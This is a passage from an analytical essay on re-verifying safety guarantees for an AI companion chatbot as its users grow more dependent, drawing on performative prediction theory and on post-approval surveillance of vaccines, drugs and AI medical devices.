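Re-verification can settle and still break the guarantee along the way. In the example, a setting θ is safe for the users it produces only if θ is at most 1 − sθ. When s is 0.5, the highest safe setting is 0.67, so the developer in the table breaks the guarantee every second round, at 1, 0.75 and 0.688. When s is 1.5, the highest safe setting is 0.4, and a developer taking halfway steps still exceeds it at the first and third checks.

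The developer could avoid overshooting by never making the assistant warmer again after a restriction. Its warmth would then stay at 0.5 if s is 0.5, and at 0 if s is 1.5. Both levels are safe, but an assistant with a warmth of 0 may not be worth using.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, approach the limit from the safe side. Their method starts at a setting known to cause no harm and loosens it in steps. Before each step, it adds up three quantities:

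- the harm rate that the looser setting would have among the present population;
- an allowance for sampling error;
- an allowance for the population's response, proportional to the size of the step.

The method takes the largest step that keeps the total within the limit, and stops when the steps become small. Suppose a slightly warmer assistant would make 3% of present users dependent, the sampling allowance is 0.8 points and the response allowance is 1 point. These add up to 4.8%, which is within the limit, so the step is allowed. Li and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, every setting along the way meets the limit, and that the process ends after a finite number of steps.

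In a simulation using credit data, applicants adapted to a lender's threshold. With 2,000 applicants per round, the method kept errors within a 30% limit whenever the response allowance was as large as the theorem requires, and also with some smaller allowances. Larger allowances took more rounds.

This is the closest existing result to a safe procedure for re-verification, but its assumptions are hard to meet for a companion AI. The developer needs an upper limit on how strongly users respond, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is typically unknown. A lender can work out from existing records which applicants a looser threshold would have approved, but a developer can't tell from records of a reserved assistant how many users a warmer one would make dependent, so each step would need a small randomised trial. The procedure also needs a harmless starting point, and there may be none except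 switching the assistant off.

### Strong responses and missing users

When the response is too strong for the convergence theorem, a stable point may still exist but be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that beyond the threshold, finding one is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. Researchers widely believe that no fast general method exists. With a single setting such as warmth, the developer can search for a stable point directly, so the result matters mainly for systems with many adjustable parameters.

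In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the problem by mixing models. The developer keeps the model from each round of a suitable learning algorithm and picks one of them at random for each person. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture becomes stable, on average over the people it affects, however the population responds.

A stable mixture is a weak basis for a safety guarantee. If half the users got the coldest assistant and half the warmest, a moderate average could hide serious harm in the warm half. Stability means only that no single alternative would have done better on the data the deployed models produced. It doesn't imply low harm, and Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which stable solutions have the highest possible risk. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they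 ask how many deployments it takes to reach stability. That number matters a great deal for a companion assistant because every round exposes real people to a version that may fail.

Missing data can also lead the process to a wrong result. A lender learns whether people repay only if it approves their loans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on approved applicants alone can end as far from the right model as the permitted range allows, even if the population doesn't respond to the model. Re-verification has the same weakness if the developer measures only the users who stay or who answer surveys.

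Their remedy is to assume the worst plausible value for every missing outcome. They prove that retraining then stays within a bounded distance of the true stable point, and in their lending simulation it did almost as well as retraining with complete data. Suppose that 80% of the assistant's users answer a survey and 3% of those are dependent. The overall rate is then at or below 5% only if at most 13% of non-respondents are dependent. The developer would need evidence that this condition holds before renewing the guarantee.

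### When changes in users last

The convergence theorem comes from the original theory, which assumes that the population has no memory. Under that assumption, lowering warmth from 1 back to 0.4 in the earlier example would produce the same users as starting at 0.4.

Brown and colleagues' version with memory has a stricter convergence condition. In one of their examples, the memoryless theorem allows a sensitivity of up to 1, but with memory, retraining converges only below 0.5. At 0.6, each change to the model is 1.2 times as large as the one before. They also analyse a developer who waits until the population has nearly settled before retraining. For the companion assistant, this could mean waiting months while the guarantee may already have failed.

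Even this theory assumes that the effects of past use fade, so that any two starting populations become more and more alike under an unchanged system. If some effects are permanent, a population that once used a very warm assistant never becomes like one that did not.

Suppose users respond to the warmest version they have ever used rather than the current one. With s at 1.5, a developer who starts at 0.4 can stay there. A developer who starts at 1 must drop to 0 and stay there, because 0.4 is no longer safe for these users. New users could still have the 0.4 version, so the developer would need different settings for users with different histories.

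The situation is worse if changes build up under every setting. Users of a cooler assistant might become more vulnerable at half the speed, but they would still reach the limit eventually. No setting is then stable for long-term users, and each re-verification only determines how soon the next restriction is needed. The process can end only if vulnerability levels off or the developer limits how long each person uses the assistant.

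### Responses to a failed check

Suppose a check finds that p has risen to 0.2% among long-term users, which puts their risk over 30 sessions at 5.8%. The responsible body can then restrict the assistant, require changes to it, return it to an earlier version or withdraw it.

Restricting use is the quickest response. The developer could offer the full assistant only to people with little exposure, whose risk is still within the limit. Some restrictions help less than they seem to. A daily cap on sessions slows the drift but leaves the risk over 30 sessions unchanged. Closing registration protects newcomers, but the average risk rises because long-term users then make up a growing share of all users.

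Modifying the assistant can solve the problem for longer, if a suitable change exists. The change has to reduce p by at least 15% to get back under the limit. A reduction of only 15% leaves no margin, so the guarantee would fail again almost at once if drift continued. Halving p restores the original margin, which would last about 14 weeks at the old drift rate. The developer still has to show in a trial with long-term users that the modification works, and may need to restrict use in the meantime.

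Rolling back to an earlier version makes sense if a recent update caused the harm. Engineers like this option because they know how the old software behaves, but the old guarantee only covered users as they were then. If months with a warmer version have left people with a 0.2% chance of harm per session even under the original version, the rollback fails the same check. A rollback isn't possible in the main companion example, because the software never changed.

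Withdrawal prevents all further exposure, but it may hurt people who are already attached. The guarantee does not cover this harm, because the human model describes people only while they use the assistant. Suppose 500 of 10,000 long-term users are dependent. If nothing changed, about 550 of the others would become dependent over the next 30 sessions. Immediate withdrawal would prevent those cases but cut off the 500. Whether that is worse than continuing depends on how badly people take the loss, and there is little evidence on that. Separation distress rose in the British experiment mainly as the end approached, while ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Neither study tested how dependent people react to suddenly losing a companion.

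The developer could end access at once for people who are not dependent and reduce it gradually for the rest, much as doctors taper some drugs. This requires knowing who is dependent. A proxy that flags 70% of the 500 dependent users and 5% of the others would miss 150 dependent users, who would lose the assistant overnight. It would also keep about 475 people on a product they could have left without difficulty. Offering a gradual reduction to anyone who asks would help some of the people the proxy misses.

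If the service ended, some users would probably move to an unverified rival companion, taking their habits with them. A restricted version of the assistant might be safer for them than no assistant. The certifying body can compare these options properly only if the developer has already tested ways of ending the service, for example with volunteers who agree to a gradual or sudden stop. There is little time to start such a trial after a failed check.

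## What surveillance of drugs and medical devices teaches

Tapering is one of many medical practices that grew out of problems discovered only after approval. Drug trials are usually too small and too short to reveal every harm. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including such a case. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval, and they can change a product's label, require further studies or withdraw the product.

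Most surveillance of drugs and medical devices looks for harms that existed from the first day. In a few cases, though, a treatment gradually changes the patients or the bacteria it acts on, and these cases are closer to the companion assistant problem.

### Reports without denominators

The oldest method is spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers describe harms they suspect a product caused. In the US, reports about vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) lists its weaknesses. Many events go unreported, some diagnoses are unconfirmed, and there is no unbiased comparison group. The reports also lack a denominator, because they don't show how many people received the vaccine and stayed well.

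Suppose the companion developer receives 40 complaints of dependence in one quarter and 80 in the next. The risk may have doubled, the assistant may have twice as many users, or a newspaper article may have made users twice as likely to complain.

Spontaneous reports can still reveal a rare and striking harm. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, became available to American infants in late 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and can block it. Later studies found that the risk was more than 20 times higher 3 to 14 days after vaccination than in unvaccinated infants. By the time the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine, over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose. The reports revealed the harm because intussusception is an emergency and occurred soon after the injection. Attachment to a chatbot develops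 too gradually to be detected this way.

Reports can also suggest a risk that better data don't support. Soon after the meningitis vaccine Menactra came into use in 2005, VAERS received a small cluster of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. A second system, which followed a known population, found no increase. Davis explains that the numbers were still too small for a definitive answer but reassuring enough for vaccination to continue.

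### Active surveillance and MaxSPRT

That second system was the Vaccine Safety Datalink. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) founded it in 1990 with four health maintenance organisations, which both insure people and provide their care. It later grew to ten organisations with over nine million members. The organisations' records show who received a vaccine and what doctors diagnosed afterwards, so researchers can calculate rates and compare groups.

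In 2005 the Datalink added rapid cycle analysis, a routine of frequent checks on new vaccines. The researchers first planned to use a sequential test that compared "no increase in risk" with one chosen alternative. Davis describes a problem with this test, which resembles the problem with the fixed bets discussed earlier. If the chosen alternative is a doubling of risk but the vaccine raises the risk by 20%, the test will tend to favour "no increase".

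The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each check, it estimates the increase in risk from the data so far and measures how much better that estimate fits the data than an assumption of no increase. The adjustable stakes in the betting tests for AI serve the same purpose. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that researchers calculate the alarm threshold before surveillance begins, using the permitted rate of false alarms, the number of checks and the expected amount of data at each check. Unlike the betting tests, MaxSPRT requires an upper limit on the length of surveillance, so it suits a vaccine's first years better than a chatbot that may run indefinitely.

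Rapid cycle analysis found a real safety signal for a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (MMRV), licensed in 2005. Seizures, nearly all caused by fever, peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Researchers expected some seizures because the older measles vaccine also causes them, but children who received MMRV had 1.98 times the risk of children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). In February 2008, about two and a half years after licensing, the CDC's advisers dropped their preference for MMRV. The CDC later recommended separate injections for the first dose at 12 to 47 months, unless the parent preferred the combination, after further analyses confirmed the result.

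Signals can come sooner than that. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* simulated surveillance of a vaccine that raised two risks. The system most often detected febrile seizures two months after vaccination began, and Guillain-Barré syndrome after six. It missed the increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome in 10% of simulations. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test of MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million people. MaxSPRT detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no false alarms about two drugs included as harmless controls.

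Changes outside the product can mislead even a good sequential test. When the Datalink's researchers tried their first system on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, although earlier trials had shown the opposite. The health organisations had probably become better at recording seizures over those years. The newer vaccine's lower risk appeared only after the researchers adjusted for this trend. A companion developer who improves the questionnaire halfway through the year could make the same mistake.

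Records can also change after a test has used them. The usual assumption is that they don't, and *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption". It is especially doubtful for records of dependence. A user who denies being dependent in March may say in June that the dependence began in February, and the developer then has to revise a count that the test has already used.

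For these reasons, a signal usually leads to further study instead of an immediate decision. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes one vaccine for which researchers planned both a rapid cycle analysis and a later cohort study. The rapid cycle analysis can begin as soon as data arrive, but it initially includes too few people to adjust well for differences between the groups. The cohort study is slower but more reliable.

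### Required studies, expiry dates and withdrawal

Regulators can also make approval depend on a later study. Under accelerated approval in the US, a company may sell a drug based on early evidence while it runs a trial to confirm the benefit. Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth, received this kind of approval in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but Makena stayed on sale until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew the approval in 2023.

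An expiry date puts more pressure on the company. In Europe, regulators can grant a conditional authorisation on incomplete evidence, but it has to be renewed after a year. An ordinary authorisation has traditionally been renewed once, after five years, and then lasted indefinitely. Ending renewals suits a drug whose main uncertainties shrink as more people take it. Uncertainty about the companion assistant grows with use, so its renewals would have to continue.

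Withdrawal is the last resort, and it can come late. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) left the US market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Davis reports the argument that unacceptable risks were visible up to four years earlier. Products more often stay on sale with a new warning, a narrower group of patients or a shorter recommended course. A label change is quick and lets patients keep their treatment, but it helps only if doctors act on it. Companion apps are used without a doctor, so a warning would have to influence users who may already be attached to the app.

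### Devices that contain AI

Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues (2025) note in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* that critics have long considered the surveillance of medical devices too lenient compared with that of drugs. According to *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, device surveillance in radiology focuses more on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths than on gradual loss of performance.

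The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Because AI software often changes, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022. These plans let a manufacturer get specific future changes approved along with the original device, then make them without a new submission.

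FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts of a plan: a description of each planned change, the methods for developing and testing it (including the results it must achieve), and an assessment of the benefits and risks. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and a manufacturer that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally. The current version (2025) keeps the same three parts.

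These plans cover changes to the device but not changes in the people who use it. Under the 2024 text, manufacturers should make sure the device suits the intended patients, including their age, sex and severity of disease, but the text does not consider how the device might alter those patients. A companion developer could still borrow the format. It might plan to halve the number of reminders if the 30-session risk reaches 3.8%. The developer would first have to test this change in a trial on long-term users, and the plan would specify the trial and the reduction in risk it must find. A certifying body that had already approved the plan could then act within days of the result.

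Monitoring after release is weaker than the rules on changes. For *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the public documents on 692 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found a prospective post-release surveillance study for only 62 of them (9%). Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite this figure in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* as the share of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools that include a surveillance plan.

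The 9% measures what FDA and manufacturers disclose. The share of devices that someone actually monitors could be higher, because a manufacturer may have a monitoring plan that the public document leaves out or that doesn't involve a prospective study. It could also be lower, because a planned study may never take place. The figure also isn't direct evidence about chatbots. Dolin and colleagues leave out generative models because monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler systems that predict a diagnosis or a risk.

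Incident reports are weak evidence of whether AI medical devices are safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices had reported harms and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or people may be less likely to recognise and report the harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives some support to the second explanation. It reviewed FDA's database of incident reports and found a lot of missing, vague or misleading information, and nothing about some of the main risks of AI, such as unrepresentative training data.

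Evidence about effects on people is even scarcer. The title of a 2026 paper by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues gives the count: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A device that reads scans accurately may or may not make patients healthier.

European rules require manufacturers to monitor their devices continuously and, where appropriate, to run clinical follow-up in proportion to the risk (Ardic and Dinc, 2026, *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*). In the US, a 2025 draft guidance quoted in *From Bench to Bedside* only recommends that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance.

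FDA is now working on rules for generative AI. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no generative AI device that the agency had authorised. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper that covers monitoring after release, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses. The agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include guidance on AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). But US law does not count software for a healthy lifestyle as a device if it is unrelated to treating or preventing disease. The rules would therefore probably cover an AI companion sold as a treatment for depression but not one sold for company.

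Some health researchers have begun to monitor changes in users. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, think people's prompts and expectations will keep changing as they gain experience with a model. They consider complaints and serious incidents insufficient for detecting these changes. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* makes a related point about clinics, where a system's error statistics may not show how nurses and patients respond to it.

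### Treatments that change the people or bacteria they act on

Four medical cases resemble induced drift.

| Case | What researchers monitored | What was revised | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbapenem antibiotics | Resistance in bacteria from patients | The test result that counts as treatable | 14 years from an early resistant sample to the new US threshold |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Strains that cause serious infections | The strains in the vaccine | 10 years |
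| Benzodiazepines | Withdrawal symptoms, misuse and overdoses | Warnings, length of treatment and advice on stopping | 28 years to British limits, 60 to the strongest US warning |
| AI in colonoscopy | Doctors' detection rate without AI | No rule by the time of publication | 3 months to measure a change, over 3 years to publish it |

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Laboratories measure the lowest concentration of a drug that stops a sample from growing and compare it with a breakpoint, the highest such concentration at which they report the bacterium as susceptible. The breakpoint resembles a parameter of a human model because it links a laboratory measurement to the patient's probable outcome.

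Carbapenems are antibiotics that doctors often keep for severe infections. In 1996, a US hospital sample contained bacteria with KPC, an enzyme that breaks these drugs down. Labs classify bacteria as susceptible to a drug if a concentration at or below a set breakpoint stops their growth, and some bacteria with such enzymes still met the old breakpoint. In 2010, the US standards body lowered the breakpoint for two carbapenems, imipenem and meropenem, from 4 to 1 milligram per litre in a common family of gut bacteria. New knowledge about dosing also contributed to this change, so the 14-year gap doesn't only reflect how long it took to respond to drift.

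Many laboratories couldn't apply the new breakpoint as soon as the standard changed, because the manufacturers of their automated machines had to validate it first. Years later, Humphries and colleagues (2018) found that more than a quarter of the Californian laboratories they surveyed still used the old one. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, didn't require its members to stop using outdated breakpoints until January 2024. Similarly, re-certifying a companion assistant doesn't protect people who still use old versions, or other companies' products built on the old human model.

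Pneumococcus is a bacterium with about 100 known types. The vaccine that the US introduced in 2000 protected against seven of them. Pilishvili and colleagues (2010) found that serious infections from those seven types fell from 15.5 per 100,000 people in 1998–99 to 1.0 in 2007. But infections from type 19A, which the vaccine did not cover, rose from 0.8 to 2.7, and those from other uncovered types rose from 6.1 to 7.9. These increases offset about a quarter of the decline. In 2010, a vaccine against 13 types, including 19A, replaced the first.

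The network that produced these figures began before the vaccine arrived and collected bacteria from all patients with serious infections in its areas, vaccinated or not. Researchers therefore had a baseline and could see that unvaccinated adults were also being exposed to different strains. It was still hard to tell how much of the American increase in type 19A was due to the vaccine. Type 19A also spread in South Korea and Israel before those countries used the vaccine widely, probably with help from antibiotics, so some of the American increase may have been outside drift.

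**Drugs that cause dependence.** With repeated use, the body can develop tolerance to a drug, so that the same dose has less effect, and may react badly when the drug stops. The first benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, went on sale in 1960, and within about a year doctors had described withdrawal symptoms after high doses. In 1988, British regulators advised limiting treatment to two to four weeks. In 2020, the FDA added dependence and withdrawal to the boxed warning, its most prominent kind, for the whole class. The signs had been available for decades, so the delay was mostly in acting on them.

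People also need a plan for stopping. A 2025 guideline from the American Society of Addiction Medicine and other groups suggests starting by cutting the dose 5% to 10% every two to four weeks. Cutting the current dose by 10% every two weeks halves the original dose in about 14 weeks and reduces it to a tenth in about 44. At the same pace, a companion assistant's validity window would pass before a dependent user had halved her use. A developer's guarantee should therefore cover the taper as well as normal use.

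Evidence on opioids shows why neither stopping nor tapering is automatically safe. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied 113,618 Americans on stable, high doses. Patients whose doses were reduced had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal crises per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among the others. Doctors may have reduced the doses of patients who were already in trouble, so tapering may not explain the whole difference. The difference is still large enough to make reducing everyone's use a poor default response to a failed check. For chatbots, nobody yet knows whether gradual reduction helps, or whether what to reduce is time, warmth or the number of reminders.

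**Colonoscopy with AI.** The case closest to a guarantee about users comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

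The natural interpretation is that doctors came to rely on the AI and searched less carefully without it. If so, tests of doctors working with the AI could show good results while the doctors' own skill declined. The researchers could measure how doctors performed without AI because a trial at the centres had them do some examinations without it, depending on the date. Ordinary surveillance would have recorded no malfunction.

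But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The number of examinations at the centres also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. All 19 doctors were experienced, which leaves open whether beginners would lose more skill or never acquire it. Introducing the AI three months later at some centres would have separated its effect from many of the other possible causes.

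### What companion regulation could borrow

The first practice to borrow is the registry, a list of users whom researchers follow at fixed times, even after they stop using the product. A registry would supply the number of users being followed, which is needed to calculate how common a problem is and which complaints don't provide. Each entry would need the dates of use, the number of sessions and the version of the assistant. Without the version, researchers could not tell a change in the users from a change in the software.

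Sequential tests can also be used for the companion assistant, which is in one respect an easier case than a vaccine. Klein and colleagues (2010) estimated that MMRV caused one extra febrile seizure for every 2,300 doses, which is why the Datalink needed so many children. The companion guarantee has a margin of 2.04 percentage points, or one extra dependent user in 49. That excess is about 47 times as large, so a few thousand users can be enough to detect it. But there is no reliable record of who has become dependent.

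The Datalink also lets the monitor stay independent of the manufacturer without receiving private records. Each health organisation keeps its data behind its own firewall. A central office sends out a program, and each organisation returns only a few counts, such as how many people received the vaccine that week and how many had a seizure. Davis recommends resisting every request to add more variables, because larger data sets are slower to produce. For a companion assistant, the company would hold the session counts while an independent body ran the interviews. A code could link the two, so that the company never learned which users had reported dependence.

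Drug companies also expose a few people before they expose many. A developer could do the same by letting informed volunteers start before everyone else. At one session a day, observing the next 30 sessions takes 30 days, and repeating the verification takes about 30 more. If the volunteers start 60 days early, their results are ready as other users reach the start of those 30 sessions. The certifying body could then extend the guarantee step by step from measured rates instead of a curve extrapolated from an eight-week trial. But volunteers would bear more of the risk, and their head start would be much less useful if the developer replaced the assistant on day 59.

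### Where the comparison breaks down

That last problem is the strongest objection to the analogy. Tablets from the same factory are nearly identical in the first year and the fifth, so reports from both years concern the same drug. A chatbot's developer may replace the underlying model within months, and a chatbot with memory differs from one user to the next. The influenza vaccine offers a partial answer. Regulators accept new strains as often as every year without demanding a full efficacy trial, because the manufacturing process stays the same and they know roughly what the change does. Nobody can yet make the same case for giving a companion assistant a new personality.

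Dose is also harder to measure for a chatbot than for a drug. Ten milligrams of a drug is the same quantity for every patient, even if its effect varies, but ten sessions with a chatbot could be ten requests for recipes or ten conversations about a divorce. Personal and non-personal topics had different effects in the ChatGPT trial. Counting only personal conversations would be a closer measure of dose, but someone would have to classify them.

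Vaccine researchers also have a clearly defined outcome to look for. A scan can confirm intussusception, and researchers can check whether the infant had it in the two weeks after vaccination. Dependence on a chatbot still has no agreed test and no short period after exposure in which to look for it, and a sequential test cannot make up for the lack of a definition.

Good comparison groups are also becoming harder to find. The Datalink could compare children who received different vaccines. When nearly everyone receives a product, researchers can use earlier rates instead. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, for example, tested each month's figures against rates from a background period. Dependence on chatbots has no earlier rate. Researchers can look at earlier figures for loneliness and time spent with friends, but those were already changing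 before chatbots arrived.

Drug approval rarely rests on a fixed numerical limit. Regulators weigh benefits against risks, and may accept a serious side effect in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a vaccine for healthy infants. They can therefore reverse a decision without having violated a guarantee. A guarantee with a 5% limit is stricter, so it is easier both to test and to violate. Medicine has no ready procedure for calculating how much drift it would take to exceed such a limit.

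Some of these differences weaken the analogy more than others. Researchers could solve the lack of a diagnosis with agreed scales and repeated interviews. A developer can partly address the lack of unexposed people by randomising who gets access at launch. The pace of releases is a harder problem, because even the simulated vaccine signals took two to six months to appear, and confirming a signal takes longer. To meet medical standards of evidence, a developer would have to keep each version unchanged long enough to collect that evidence, at least for the users with the most exposure.

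The pneumococcal network is probably a better part of medicine to copy first than drug safety reporting. Drug safety reporting depends on someone connecting a harm with a product, and users who are attached to an AI companion may not do so. The pneumococcal network tracked the population, including people who had never had the vaccine. An equivalent for AI companions would be a regular public survey of users and non-users, covering loneliness, time with friends and failed attempts to cut down on chatbots. It would have to start before the next widely used companion is released, since nobody can collect the baseline afterwards.
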